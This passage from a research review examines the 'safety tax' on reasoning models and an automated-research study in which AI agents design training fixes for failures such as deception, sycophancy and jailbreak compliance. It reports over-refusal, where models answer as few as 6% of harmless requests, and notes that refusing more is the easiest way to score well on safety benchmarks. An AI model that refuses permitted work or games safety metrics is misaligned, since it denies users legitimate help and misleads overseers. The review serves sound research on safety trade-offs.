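Later researchers have mostly tried to lower the safety tax by changing the examples or the training procedure. Huang and colleagues suspected that SafeChain did little damage to the DeepSeek model because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's examples. *ThinkSafe* (2026) goes further by steering a model towards refusing, having it write its own safety reasoning, and training it on the result. The paper reports favourable trade-offs between safety and reasoning on two families of open models.

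Other remedies protect the model's existing abilities more directly. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. The method in *SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects moderately difficult examples, and then trains the model with rewards that a program can verify.

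Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, changed the training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of every token in the examples. Their version stops raising a token's probability once it exceeds the probability that a recent copy of the model gives the same token by a set proportion, 28% in their main experiments. This prevents the large changes that tend to damage unrelated skills.

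Zhu and colleagues first tested the method with mathematics training. A 7-billion-parameter model followed instructions correctly 73.9% of the time before training. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 54.4%, while the new method reduced it only to 73.0%. In a separate alignment experiment, the method largely preserved general abilities that ordinary fine-tuning damaged. That experiment used examples of preferred answers, so it gives little information about how much ability a model loses when it is taught to refuse.

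These results suggest that much of the tax that Huang and colleagues measured came from the training recipe. However, most of the evidence comes from researchers testing their own remedies on open models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* concluded in 2025 that the remedies then available reduced the tax but left a slight loss.

Research on the safety tax also shows why the tax may not keep falling. Reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%, so developers had to do a second round of safety training. Researchers can lower the tax for one kind of model while a new kind raises it again, as looped designs may do for the monitorability tax. The overall tax will fall only if researchers lower it faster than new kinds of models raise it.

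### Automated researchers that must preserve capability

AI agents might speed up the search for cheap methods. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports such a search, carried out in Anthropic's fellowship programme, for ten failures including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and applied it to an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, which took about 30 minutes on one GPU.

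A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. For example, a method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 scored 25%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if performance on any benchmark does not improve. The agents could not train on benchmark questions or on answers written by a stronger model.

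Each method also had to preserve the model's knowledge, arithmetic and ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues gave the original and trained models a test of each ability and disqualified a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the original's.

For all ten failures, the agents' best method improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and it also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers paid 28 experienced people for 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

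Another experiment was closer to a developer's real work. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had produced about 2,400 examples that raised the model's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. If these results hold up in deployed models, agents could greatly reduce the development tax.

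### Whether the search excludes costly methods

A search that excludes every method that measurably reduces capability applies the same standard as a developer who would accept no loss of capability for safety. It could therefore discard valuable methods that reduce capability before any developer could consider them.

In the experiments on small models, the capability check was too weak to detect losses that could matter to a developer. A score of about 70% on 200 questions has a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so the confidence intervals of two scores overlap unless the scores differ by about 12 or 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A developer might well reject a method over a loss that large, even though these methods passed the capability check.

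In the larger experiments, Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that increased over-refusal. Twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6 overall. The best method without that restriction scored 48.0 and did better on nine of the ten failures. It achieved 43% of the possible improvement on helping with harmful tasks, compared with 9% for the method that passed, and 58% on self-harm, compared with 13%. Every method that scored between the two failed the over-refusal check.

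The disqualified method averaged 1.87 for over-refusal on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, above the limit of about 1.02. The rating comes from the audit's adversarial conversations, so it does not measure how often the model would refuse ordinary customers. A developer worried about serious misuse might have accepted that much over-refusal for twice the safety score, but one selling a general assistant might not have.

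Chen and colleagues had good reason for the check, because refusing more requests is the easiest way to look safer. When they had agents optimise a single jailbreak benchmark, the disqualified methods achieved 80% of the possible improvement and the accepted ones only 29%. But some of the disqualified models answered as few as 6% of harmless requests, and the required minimum was 58%. In a similar experiment on a 72-billion-parameter model, the four highest-scoring methods made the model worse at basic arithmetic and more prone to refuse.

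A pass-or-fail check rejects a valuable method with large drawbacks just as it rejects a useless one. Anthropic's prototype classifiers would probably have failed such a check because they refused too many harmless requests. The company kept working on them because they were very hard to defeat, and later versions had much smaller drawbacks. An automated search can also improve a disqualified method, and 63% of the agents' methods included a component meant to preserve general abilities. But the agents had no incentive to pursue a method that would need far more work before it passed.

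The 30-minute limit also excludes costly methods. Because of it, the agents rarely used reinforcement learning and could not have tried filtering the pretraining data. If researchers come to rely on searches like this, the published methods will already have been selected for low cost, so comparing them with the adopted methods would understate the selection bias. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by publishing the results of the disqualified method next to those of the winner. Researchers could go further by reporting the best safety score at each level of over-refusal, so that developers willing to accept more over-refusal for more safety could choose for themselves.
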